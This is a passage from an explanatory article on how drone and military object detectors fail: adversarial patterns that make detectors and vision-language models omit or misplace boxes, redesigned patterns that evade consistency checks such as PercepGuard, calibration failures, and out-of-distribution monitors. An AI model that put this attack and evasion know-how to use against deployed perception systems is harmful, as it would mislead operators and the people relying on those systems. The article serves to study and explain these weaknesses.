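A deceptive pattern can make a detector draw no box or draw one in the wrong place. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, compared six detectors with five vision-language models, which take an image and a written request such as "locate the person". With full access to each model, they computed a separate pattern for it and pasted the pattern digitally onto the middle of a person, without printing or photographing anything.

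Any patch hides part of the person, so the count includes only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey patch of the same size. The failures are classed as omission (no box), substitution (a box on the pattern) or displacement (a box that matches neither the person nor the pattern). The table shows failures for four of the eleven models, as a percentage of the images counted. The street images were taken from a moving vehicle and are unlike those used to compute the patterns.

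| Model and images | All failures | Omission | Substitution | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (detector), similar images | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| YOLO11s, street images | 86.1 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| GDINO-Base (detector), similar images | 54.9 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| GDINO-Base, street images | 40.2 | 1.4 | 18.0 | 20.9 |
| InternVL3-2B (vision-language), similar images | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
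| InternVL3-2B, street images | 35.4 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (vision-language), similar images | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, street images | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 38.8 |

Across all eleven models, failure rates on similar images ranged from 18% to 78% for detectors and from 9% to 58% for vision-language models. The kind of failure depended largely on how a model produces its output. YOLO11s discards any box whose score falls below a threshold, so a pattern can remove the box by lowering its score. InternVL3-2B begins its answer with a marker that indicates a box, so a pattern that suppresses the marker also removes the box. Qwen3-VL-2B writes coordinates as ordinary text whether or not it has found the person, so the pattern can only move the box.

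Later stages can notice a missing box more easily than a wrong one. If the software expects a person at a certain spot from the track and no box appears there, it can register a gap, search a wider area or alert the operator. A wrong box has the same form as a right one, so the software uses it to update the track, turn the camera and estimate distance from a false size. Software that compares each box with the predicted position may catch a displaced box if it lands far from that position. A substituted box is harder to catch because the pattern moves with the person. FlyTrap works by substitution, and the drones flew towards the umbrella.

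Omissions have this advantage only when something else indicates that an object should be there. Every image in the comparison contained exactly one person, so an empty answer was always an error. When a drone searches a field for the first time, a missed tank and an empty field give the same output.

Some boxes classed as displaced may still cover much of the person, because a box counts as wrong if its overlap score with the true box is below 0.5. Raising the limit to 0.9 increased Qwen3-VL-2B's failure rate on similar images from 20% to 96%, still with no omissions. The street results for InternVL3-2B are weaker evidence than the others, since it found the person behind the grey patch in only 305 of the 999 images.

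### How far the laboratory results carry

Xie and colleagues argue that it is realistic to assume an attacker knows the network, because the attacker can buy the same drone and reverse-engineer it. An army can do the same with drones that crash on its side of the front. The researchers' flights also show that a pattern can work on a commercial product whose software the attacker has never seen.

In the same study, the patterns worked much less well against networks they were not designed for. The average success score on video fell from 54% to 4% for the patterns built for close approach, and from 34% to 13% for the simpler patterns, including the one that resembles a person. Liang and colleagues' collection includes photographs of people in shirts with patterns designed against older detectors. The shirts had no effect on the newer models, which found at least 95% of the people wearing them.

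Distance also limits deceptive patterns. FlyTrap worked well up to 20 metres and might reach 30 or 40, while CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 km in combat. Through the same lens, a pattern 200 pixels wide at 20 metres is 4 pixels wide at 1 km, too few to show any detail. Liang and colleagues prepared their patterns for brightness changes of up to 10% and rotations of up to 20 degrees, but a cloud can easily change the light by more than that, and a turn in the road can easily rotate the pattern further. A Painted truck can't keep its pattern facing a drone the way a person can with an umbrella, because the truck has to follow the road.

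Nets and branches work even at long range, and soldiers can use them without knowing anything about the neural network, so they are probably a larger problem than computed patterns for software that searches for vehicles. Patterns computed to fool the network are more plausible in the last seconds of an attack, when the camera is close and the drone may be steering itself.

### What defences have achieved

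One family of defences checks whether the output is consistent over time or with a second source. Xie and colleagues tested three such checks. PercepGuard examines whether a box has moved over the last ten frames as its label would suggest. VOGUES compares the tracker with a separate detector and with the person's posture. The team then redesigned its patterns to evade each check. The table shows how often the checks raised an alarm, averaged over four trackers:

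| Check | No attack | Original pattern | Redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

VOGUES seems to work better, but it also raised an alarm for 66.3% of frames with an ordinary umbrella, so it could not distinguish the attack from a harmless object. The third check, VisionGuard, looks for unexpected changes in the drone's own motion. It failed at every setting the team tried, though only in a small simulation. The patterns remained almost as effective when they evaded the checks. PercepGuard can therefore catch an attacker who is unaware of it, but it offers little protection against one who knows it is there.

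*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) examines a similar way to detect disguised uncrewed boats, by checking whether a vessel's movement fits its label. An attacker who knew of the check would probably have to steer the boat like the vessel it imitates, which could mean going slower.

Other methods try to make the network itself harder to fool. Xie and colleagues knew of none with a guarantee for software that tracks a single object. One method cleans each image before tracking, but it is too slow for a drone in flight and deals with tiny changes to pixels rather than printed patterns.

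The usual response in the field is to retrain the system on the new disguises. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that it was continuously adapting to Russian camouflage, but gave no details. Widening the range of appearances that a system classifies as a military vehicle also produces more false positives. As an example, Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that nobody would want an algorithm trained on military buses to detect school buses too.

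## Why confidence stays high when accuracy falls

A wrong label does less harm if it comes with a low confidence score, because the user then has a reason to check it. In the Air Force missile test, confidence reportedly stayed around 90% while accuracy was about 25%. This gap is partly due to how a classifier calculates its confidence.

### Where the score comes from

A network that sorts vehicles into tanks, trucks and launchers gives each class a score, which softmax turns into a probability. As before, each probability is e^score divided by the sum for all classes:

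| Class | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4 | 54.6 | 84% |
| Truck | 2 | 7.4 | 11% |
| Launcher | 1 | 2.7 | 4% |

Suppose a network gives an object scores of 4, 2 and 1 for three classes. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities, and the network's confidence is the highest of the three, here 84%. Subtracting 5 from every score gives −1, −3 and −4. The object now matches all three classes much less well, but the confidence is still 84% because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. It compares the classes with one another, and no step checks whether the object belongs to any of them.

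Training also raises confidence. The usual penalty for a correctly classified tank falls from 0.105 at 90% confidence to 0.010 at 99%, so training keeps widening the gaps between scores even after the network classifies every training image correctly. The penalty is never calculated for objects outside the three classes, so it does not lower the network's confidence when it labels them.

### A tractor with tracks

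Suppose that only the tanks in the training images had tracks or turrets. Tracks add 3 to the tank score and a turret adds 2. A farm tractor with tracks then gets this result:

| Object | Tank score | Truck score | Launcher score | Confidence in "tank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 5 | 0 | −1 | 99% |
| Tractor | 3 | 0 | −1 | 94% |
| Tractor, all scores doubled | 6 | 0 | −2 | 99.7% |

The missing turret lowers the tractor's confidence score by only five points. The last row shows what could happen if the tractor's tracks were so large and sharp that the network's features responded twice as strongly. The tractor would then look even less like the training images, yet its confidence score would be higher than the real tank's.

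A different tractor might get similar scores for all three classes, and then the system's confidence would be low. But high confidence on unfamiliar objects is common. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained networks on handwritten digits and then gave them images of letters. Most of the methods they compared classified the letters as digits with high confidence.

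Many object detectors score each class separately between 0 and 1, so all the scores can be low at once. Such a detector doesn't have to pick a class, but the tracks can still raise the tank score above the threshold.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure this, testers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

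ECE = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between accuracy and average confidence)

Take a system that makes 200 detections at two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Detections | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Each group contains half of the detections, so the error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20. On average, the stated confidence differs from the accuracy by 20 percentage points.

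Calibration error doesn't depend on the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a system that is too cautious can score as badly as one that is too sure. A low error also doesn't make a system useful. If half the vehicles on a road are tanks, software that labels every vehicle "tank" at 50% confidence has a calibration error of zero. Ovadia and colleagues point out this kind of trivial solution, so they also use measures that reflect how well the system separates the classes.

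Testers compare a detector's confidence with its precision instead of its accuracy, as *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) explains. Its confidence score is harder to interpret than a classifier's because, according to *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), it mixes confidence in the label with the quality of the box's position.

A tank that the detector doesn't box is left out of the calculation. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that object detectors give no probability that a region is empty. When the paper used two detectors' confidence scores as a substitute, the calibration error was 0.99 out of a possible 1. Recalibrating for regions of one size reduced the error to 0.002, but for other sizes it returned to roughly its original level. An analyst looking at a patch of woodland with no boxes therefore has no score for how likely it is to be empty.

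### Calibration under changed conditions

Ovadia and colleagues also tested networks on Hendrycks and Dietterich's artificially damaged photographs. As the damage increased, both accuracy and calibration got worse. The table shows calibration errors across all the damaged versions of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs:

| Method | Median error | Error exceeded in a quarter of conditions |
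|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Network recalibrated on clean images | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Newer networks do not all follow this pattern. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three recent designs, including ConvNeXt, were underconfident on ordinary photographs. As the images were increasingly degraded, accuracy fell, but calibration error fell too, because confidence dropped more slowly than accuracy and this offset part of the original underconfidence. For example, a network might be 80% confident and 90% right on clear images, then 72% confident and 72% right in fog. Its calibration error would fall from 0.10 to zero while its share of wrong answers rose from 10% to 28%.

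The advantage disappeared when Hekler and colleagues retrained such networks on medical images. On damaged pictures of skin conditions, calibration error again rose with the number of wrong labels. Hekler and colleagues attribute the earlier robustness to extensive training on similar photographs rather than to the networks' design. An army that adapts a general network to a small set of infrared or radar images is closer to the medical case, so its calibration will probably get worse.

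Large increases still occur in recent tests. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, calibrated networks on familiar images and then changed the kind of image:

| Change | Error on familiar images | Error after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Digits from a different collection | 1.5% | 16.2% |
| From art, cartoons and sketches to photographs | 3.8% | 22.3% |
| From photographs to sketches | 1.5% | 55.8% |

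Dong and colleagues also prove that a system can stay calibrated when its inputs change, provided that the average chance of a correct answer at each level of confidence stays the same. For example, haze might lower the system's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 for many tanks. If 90% of the answers still at 0.9 and 60% of those at 0.6 are right, the system is less accurate overall but still calibrated, and the user can see from the confidence scores which answers are more doubtful.

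Detectors often fail to lower their confidence when their accuracy falls. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares detectors for self-driving cars and finds that their confidence becomes less reliable outside the training conditions, particularly in poor visibility. DETR, a transformer-based detector, had the largest calibration error, while calibration was steadier in lighter detectors that find and label objects in one step. *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) reports calibration errors of 5.5% to 8.7% on unfamiliar street scenes and clip art for a detector built to cope with such changes, so large errors are not inevitable.

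Confidence can also fall too far. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new settings, describes both overconfidence and underconfidence, which can vary with the object's class and size and with the region. At a fixed threshold, overconfidence adds false positives and underconfidence adds misses.

Adding a second sensor doesn't necessarily prevent overconfidence. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) tests software that maps land from combined optical and radar images, some of them cloudy. One earlier model often gave high confidence to wrong answers, while another was mostly underconfident.

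Vision-language models such as CLIP can be fairly well calibrated without extra training. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP had an average calibration error of 4.4% across ten image collections. The highest was 9.1%, on satellite images of land. On a collection of aircraft types, CLIP named only 36% of the aircraft correctly, but its calibration error was 6.6%, so its confidence roughly matched its low accuracy.

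Adapting such a model to new conditions can make its confidence less reliable. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, studied methods that adjust CLIP during use, without labelled images. On difficult photographs that CLIP labelled the same way before and after the adjustment, its accuracy could not have changed, but its average confidence rose by 9 to 30 percentage points, depending on the method, and its calibration error rose by 9 to 20 points. Their remedy lowers the model's confidence wherever it has risen above CLIP's original level, without changing the label.

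Other adaptation methods retrain a detector on its own most confident detections. If the detector is confidently wrong about tractors, its mistakes become training labels.

### Why recalibration on familiar data is not enough

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same number T before applying softmax:

new probabilities = softmax(scores ÷ T)

Dividing by T = 2 turns the scores of 4, 2 and 1 from the first example into 2, 1 and 0.5, and confidence in "tank" falls from 84% to 63%. A T below 1 raises confidence. T doesn't change the order of the classes, so every object keeps its label. Developers choose T to fit labelled images that they kept out of training.

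Temperature scaling works well while conditions stay the same. Hekler and colleagues used it to reduce ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016 on ordinary photographs. But on images with the two highest levels of damage, it left the calibration error of another recent network, EVA, 0.018 and 0.034 higher than with no correction.

Correcting a network's underconfidence on clear images can make it more overconfident in fog. Suppose a network averages 80% confidence on clear images but is right 90% of the time, so its developers raise its confidence to 90%. In heavy fog, it is right only 70% of the time. Its confidence there might have been 75% without the correction, but is now 86%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 5 points to 16.

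Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, looked for a more robust correction. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as new medical scanners and wildlife cameras in new places. For single networks, adding photographs of textures unrelated to the tasks (about 10%) to the images used for recalibration improved calibration under changed conditions but often made it worse under familiar ones. For averages of several networks, the extra images tended to do harm, and recalibrating each network without them before averaging worked better.

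Even perfect recalibration wouldn't restore the lost accuracy. In the example with 200 detections, relabeling the 0.9 group as 0.6 and the 0.6 group as 0.5 would reduce the calibration error from 0.20 to zero, but 90 of the 200 detections would still be wrong. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a study in fog where recalibration improved the confidence scores, but the detector still placed its boxes less accurately. In another study it discusses, a detector was moved from one collection of street scenes to another, and most of its failures were missed objects. Both studies had set their thresholds on familiar data, and such thresholds don't guarantee the share of misses on other data.

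### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

In out-of-distribution detection, a separate monitor checks whether an image resembles anything in the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish several sources of error, using the example of a car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions a European car is designed for. A rare European sign lies within them, but the training set may contain too few examples. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that the training set does contain. A monitor that looks for differences from the training images could catch the first two problems, but it could miss the third because the sign would resemble those images.

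The easiest monitor to build flags every object with a confidence score below a threshold, such as 70%. It catches blurred vehicles that could be either a tank or a truck, but misses a misclassified tractor with a score of 94%. It also raises a false alarm whenever the network correctly identifies a tank with a score below the threshold.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately from different random starting values. If three of them label a tractor "tank", "truck" and "launcher", each with 90% confidence and 5% for each of the other two classes, the averaged probabilities are 33% for every class, which shows that they disagree. But if all three have learned to label anything with tracks a "tank", they agree and the average stays at 90%. The networks may also disagree about a real tank only because it is far away, and that disagreement is a false alarm.

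Ensembles did best overall in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, and five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. But running five networks takes about five times as much computing, which is a serious burden on a small drone. One of the tests used DNA instead of images. The networks learned to identify ten classes of bacteria, then received sequences from both those classes and 60 unknown ones. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

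A third kind of monitor measures how far an object's features lie from those of the training images. For example, a network might have just two features, one for tracks and one for a turret, each scored between 0 and 1. Tanks lie close to (1, 1) and trucks close to (0, 0). The tractor has tracks but no turret, so it lies at (1, 0), a distance of about 1 from both groups. A monitor that flags any object more than 0.5 from both groups would catch it.

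The same monitor would also flag a tank whose turret is hidden behind a wall, because that tank also lies at (1, 0). The method can detect only differences that the network's features represent, so if the network had never learned a feature for turrets, the tractor would lie among the tanks and the monitor would miss it. Roschewitz and colleagues tried a related method that uses such distances to adjust confidence. It helped considerably with mammograms from a different scanner, made calibration worse in some tests on tissue slides, and had little effect on many of the other tasks.

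A monitor that flags unknown objects can easily raise more false alarms than correct ones, because most objects are familiar. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 vehicles belong to unknown classes, and the monitor flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. It catches 18 unknown vehicles and misses two, but it also flags 49 familiar ones, so only 27% of its alarms are for unknown vehicles. If snow makes familiar tanks look strange, the monitor flags more of them, including some that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

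### Novelty that the monitor has not met

Developers can also train a monitor on examples of unfamiliar objects, or give the classifier an "other" class, using vehicles that are not targets, such as tractors, buses and excavators. But the software may then learn to recognise those particular vehicles rather than unfamiliarity in general, and could still label a combine harvester or a new kind of decoy as a "tank". The monitor can also learn a shortcut, such as relying on the background if all the tractors in its training images stand in green fields.

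The texture experiment is some evidence against this objection. Photographs of textures look nothing like mammograms, yet adding them improved the calibration of single networks on medical images as well as ordinary photographs, so one kind of novelty can help with another. But the experiment measured confidence in known classes under new conditions and did not test whether the networks could reject objects from unknown classes, so it is weak evidence that a monitor trained on buses would catch a harvester.

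A more direct test is to leave one type of unfamiliar vehicle out of the monitor's training at a time. Developers would train the monitor on tractors and buses, test it on excavators, and then repeat the test with each of the other two left out. If it catches 95% of new tractors when tractors were in its training set but only 40% when they were not, 40% is the better estimate of how it will do on an unknown vehicle. Even 40% may be too optimistic against an opponent, who can keep trying disguises until one gets past the monitor.

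Monitors based on distance don't need examples of unfamiliar objects for training, so they depend less on the developers' guesses about what those objects will be. But someone still has to set the limit beyond which an object counts as unfamiliar, and if the developers choose the limit that best separates tanks from tractors, some of that dependence remains.

### Declining to answer

A system can use its confidence or a monitor's alarm to decide when to withhold a label. How much this helps depends on how well that signal separates right answers from wrong ones. In the calibration example, 110 of the 200 detections (55%) were right. If the system answers only at 0.9 confidence, it withholds half of its answers, and accuracy rises to just 60%. Recalibration would not improve this result, because the same 100 detections would still rank highest. But it would show a user who requires 90% accuracy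 that none of the answers is reliable enough.

A system can also refuse partially, by using conformal prediction to give a set of possible labels instead of a single one. In a simple version, developers take labelled examples and find the threshold that the system's probability for the correct label meets in 90% of them. If the threshold is 10%, the system lists every label with a probability of at least 10%. The vehicle at the start of this section, with 84% for "tank" and 11% for "truck", would get both labels, so the user would know that the system had not ruled out a truck.

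*Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) applies this approach to vision-language models, with guarantees based on a small set of labelled examples. In the standard form, the labels the system lists will include the correct one about 90% of the time on average, provided that new objects come from the same distribution as the examples. That guarantee doesn't cover the tractor. The tractor's probabilities were 94% for "tank", 5% for "truck" and 2% for "launcher", so the system would list only "tank".

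The designers also have to decide what happens after a refusal. If the software removes the box, a tank detected with low confidence is missed, whereas a box labelled "unknown vehicle" keeps the object in view. Hodge and colleagues include the response to a monitor's alarms in the plan for deploying a system. A label for unknown objects is not enough by itself. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software had the label "other" but treated every object that received it as stationary.

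## Where errors fall: object, condition and time

A detector's misses are unevenly distributed. One that misses a tenth of all tanks may find nearly all those in open country and hardly any between houses, or it may lose one tank for several seconds while following the others continuously. Confidence scores reveal only part of this pattern, because a tank that the detector never boxes has no score. To find the rest, testers must compare the detector's boxes with the objects' true positions and sort the mistakes.

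### Kinds of detection error

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) introduced a toolbox that sorts mistakes by whether the label is right and how much the box overlaps a real object, measured by the IoU score described earlier.

| Error | Label | Overlap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | None | None | A tank without any box |
| Background | Any | Below 0.1 | A "tank" box on a rock |
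| Wrong class | Wrong | 0.5 or more | A neat box around a tank, labelled "truck" |
| Wrong position | Right | 0.1 to 0.5 | A "tank" box that covers only the turret |
| Wrong class and position | Wrong | 0.1 to 0.5 | A "truck" box that covers only the turret |
| Duplicate | Right | 0.5 or more | A second "tank" box on the same tank |

An analyst can still look at a tank labelled "truck" and correct the label, while a missed tank leaves nothing to check.

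TIDE corrects every mistake of one kind, recalculates the mean average precision (mAP) and records the rise. If a detector has an mAP of 32 and would have 44 if the missed objects didn't count, then missed objects lower its mAP by 12 points. A plain count of each kind of mistake would mislead, because a false box with a confidence score of 0.05 does far less harm than one with a score of 0.95.

TIDE starts from the detector's original results each time it calculates the effect of correcting one kind of error. An older method kept each correction while making the next, which exaggerated the effect of the last kind of error corrected. With TIDE, the original score and the separate gains don't add up to 100. One detector that Bolya and colleagues tested had an mAP of 58.1. Removing its false positives would add 15.9 points and removing its false negatives would add 17.8. These figures total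 91.8, but removing both kinds of error at once would raise the mAP to 100.

Farooqui, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head*, applied TIDE to YOLOv10n, a detector small enough to run on a drone. They tested it on images from VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs of people and vehicles in 14 Chinese cities. Rui, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Spatial to Spectral*, give the same error breakdown for other detectors, including YOLOv11-S and the transformer-based RT-DETR-R18. They don't say which image collection they used for the breakdown, but three of its scores for small objects match their VisDrone results.

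| Points of mAP lost to | YOLOv10n | YOLOv11-S | RT-DETR-R18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed objects | 12.3 | 7.1 | 15.0 |
| Background | 8.1 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Wrong position | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Wrong class | 3.8 | 22.0 | 16.5 |
| Wrong class and position | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Duplicates | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Duplicates hardly matter in either paper, but the results differ for almost every other type of error. YOLOv10n and YOLOv11-S are close relatives, so a sixfold difference in wrong-class errors probably comes at least partly from how each team ran its test. One possible cause is the number of low-scoring boxes each team kept. If the only box on a tank is a low-scoring one labelled "truck", TIDE records a wrong class, or a missed object if the team has already discarded low-scoring boxes. Anyone who wants to know how a system will fail in use should therefore run the breakdown at the score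 threshold the system will use.

The labels in the test set also affect the result. Bolya and colleagues examined one detector's most confident errors on the COCO photographs and found that faults in the labels, such as unmarked objects, accounted for 50 of the top 100 background errors and 30 of the top 100 position errors. The required overlap matters even more. When it was raised from 0.5 to 0.9, the same detector lost 55.1 points to position errors instead of 6.2.

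TIDE describes the detector's output but doesn't locate the fault inside the network. According to *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), most errors that TIDE counts as wrong position come from the part that classifies objects, not the part that places the boxes. This could happen if the network produced a good box and a poor one for the same tank but gave the good one too low a score.

### Small, hidden and rare objects

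Size has a large effect in drone images because most objects are tiny. In VisDrone's training images, 54% of objects are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, and 22% are smaller than 16 by 16. A car may be less than 20 pixels wide in a picture 1,920 pixels wide. Farooqui and colleagues shrink the pictures to 640 pixels wide before detection, which leaves that car less than 7 pixels wide. YOLOv10n's finest detection grid has cells 8 pixels wide, so the car is narrower than one cell.

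More detail disappears inside the network, which repeatedly lowers the image's resolution. A row of pixels with brightness values of 140, 100, 140 and 100 forms stripes, but averaging neighbouring pairs gives 120 and 120, which removes them. Rui and colleagues argue that this affects small objects most because fine detail makes up so much of their image. Across the 25 detectors they compare on VisDrone, average precision for small objects ranges from 11.6 to 23.2 out of 100.

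A finer grid helps a little. Farooqui and colleagues added a grid with cells 4 pixels wide and removed the coarsest one, since objects larger than 256 by 256 pixels make up less than 1% of VisDrone. These changes raised mAP from 31.8 to 33.1, and three further changes raised it to 35.1. They point out that an object of 4 by 4 pixels has almost no texture to recognise, regardless of the grid used.

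Occlusion makes a large target effectively like a smaller one. If a wall hides 60% of a tank, the network has only the other 40% of its pixels to work with. Occlusion can also change the type of error. If the annotator drew a box around the whole tank and the detector boxes only the visible part, the overlap is 0.4, so TIDE counts a position error even though the detector found all of the tank that was visible.

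Farooqui and colleagues describe three scenes that illustrate such errors, though three are too few to give an error rate. At a crowded junction with 23 pedestrians, YOLOv10n detected 15 and the improved version detected 20. The three that the improved version missed stood largely behind other people. In another scene, the improved version detected four of six tiny tricycles that YOLOv10n had missed, but it also drew two duplicate boxes on a partly hidden bus. Rui and colleagues also list heavily hidden, tightly clustered and extremely small objects among the cases that remain difficult for their own detector.

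Accuracy also varies widely between classes:

| Class | YOLOv10n | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 73.0 | 75.9 |
| Bus | 46.0 | 49.8 |
| Pedestrian | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Truck | 28.4 | 31.6 |
| Tricycle | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| Bicycle | 9.2 | 12.7 |

The figures are average precision. Rarity seems to explain much of the difference between classes, since cars are among the most common objects in VisDrone and bicycles and tricycles are rare. It doesn't explain why the detector does better on buses, which make up only about 2% of the training objects, than on pedestrians, which are very common. A bus is much larger than a pedestrian and looks less like other things on the road. Collecting more pictures of a rare class may therefore not be enough if its members are also small.

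The improved version gained between 2.6 and 3.9 points in each of the ten classes, so the gap between cars and bicycles hardly changed (63.8 points before, 63.2 after). A rare class may matter most to an army. Missile launchers, for example, are far less common than lorries, and their crews have good reason to hide them.

### Scenes and weather

A detector's accuracy depends on the place shown in the image, even when the objects are large and belong to a single class. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained three vehicle detectors on each of three collections of overhead photographs, then tested the nine resulting detectors on 5,453 AI-generated images of nine types of scene. At a scale of about 12.5 cm per pixel, a 4.5-metre car is 36 pixels long, which makes it much easier to detect than most of the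 cars in VisDrone.

All nine combinations scored more than one point below their own overall scores on city scenes. Seven did so on industrial scenes and two on desert scenes. The weakness in cities therefore did not depend on one network design or training set.

Panev and colleagues then added about 2,000 real photographs for each weak type of scene they chose to strengthen, to training sets that already held tens of thousands of images. The overall score rose by 0.9 to 13.4 points. When they instead added the same number of images without regard to the weak scenes, two of the three detectors got worse in most types of scene. Knowing where the errors fall can therefore greatly reduce the amount of data that has to be collected.

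These gains were measured on artificial images, and all the extra city photographs came from Miami. The labels may also miss some vehicles. Two other models proposed boxes for the vehicles in the artificial images, and a person accepted or rejected each one. A vehicle that neither model proposed would have no label, so detecting it would count as a false positive.

Different models can also have different weak points. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on generated pictures of everyday objects with 14 changes of weather and style, each at five strengths. The ranking of the classifiers varied with the type of change and its strength. The study also recorded a failure point for every picture, the lowest strength at which a classifier gets it wrong. If one classifier's failure points for snow are mostly at light snowfall and another's are mostly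 at heavy snowfall, the second could correct many of the first's errors in light snow.

### Runs of missed frames

Video gives the software many chances to find the same tank. Suppose a detector misses the tank in 10% of frames. If every frame were an independent trial, the chance that it misses any given five frames in a row would be 1 in 100,000:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

But the next frame shows nearly the same picture, with the same branch in front of the tank and the same glare. If another miss follows each miss 80% of the time, the chance is about 4 in 100:

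0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.041

The average miss rate is 10% whether or not the misses cluster. When they do, the detector loses a tank it found in the previous frame only about 2% of the time, but each gap lasts five frames on average, compared with just over one frame without clustering. A long enough gap can end the track.

Clustering also makes test results less precise. Under these assumptions, 1,000 frames contain only as much information about the miss rate as 125 independent frames. By the formula given earlier, the margin of error on the 10% miss rate is about 5 percentage points, but a tester who treated the frames as independent would report 2.

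Even this calculation can be too optimistic, because it gives the tank a 20% chance of reappearing in every new frame. Suppose instead that 5% of tanks stand under nets and the detector never finds them, while it misses the others in about 5% of frames. The average miss rate is still about 10%, but the chance of five misses in a row, or even a hundred, is now about 5%. Watching for longer helps with a passing branch or a flicker, but not with a tank that the detector cannot recognise.

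False positives persist in the same way. Some systems report a target only after several detections in a row, which removes brief errors such as those caused by sunlight flashing on water. A rock that looks like a tank from the drone's position will probably look like one in the next frame too, so the system still reports it.

A system can also be right on one video frame and wrong on the next, even when the two look identical to a person. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, collected 3,139 sets of neighbouring frames that people had judged to be very similar. They counted an answer as right only if the classifier also got the similar frames right. By this stricter rule, the median classifier lost 16 percentage points of accuracy on one of two collections and 10 on the other. Three detectors lost a median of 14 points of mean average precision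 (mAP).

Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher (2026), in *Differences in Detection*, found a related instability in a current detector. When they added random noise to photographs, the detector lost objects it had found before, but it also found some it had missed in the clean pictures. Objects with scores close to the threshold would behave like this, since a tiny change can move their scores across it in either direction. Combining several frames should help with these objects, because the chance variations partly cancel out.

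Developers of self-driving cars need realistic patterns of error when they test driving software in a simulator. A perception error model takes the true positions of the simulated cars and pedestrians and adds misses and position errors before passing them to the driving software. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* to study how different errors affect a car's behaviour. If such a model missed an object in 10% of frames at random, the simulated car would almost never face a half-second gap in detection. Under the 80% rule, where each miss has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the chance that a gap covers any given 15 frames is about 1 in 230. At 30 frames a second, that is common enough for a half-second gap to appear in a short drive.

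### Errors that copies and separate models share

Identical copies of a network give the same answer to the same image. Drones carrying these copies film a vehicle from different sides, so the copies won't always fail together, but they share every gap in the training data.

Suppose that ten drones each search for a different launcher, and that their common software misses 10% of launchers. If the misses were independent, the chance that all ten drones fail would be 1 in 10 billion. But perhaps the 10% consists of launchers under a new type of net. On the day the enemy puts that net over all ten launchers, all ten drones fail. (Copies also share repairs, so one good update can remove the fault from the whole fleet.)

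Buying a second, separately trained network seems an obvious remedy. Whether it works depends on how often the two networks fail on the same images, which researchers measure with a score called error consistency, or κ (kappa). Two networks that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of images by chance alone, being both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. The score measures agreement beyond that level:

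κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two networks are both right or both wrong on 94% of images, κ is (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.67. A κ of 0 means they share no more errors than chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

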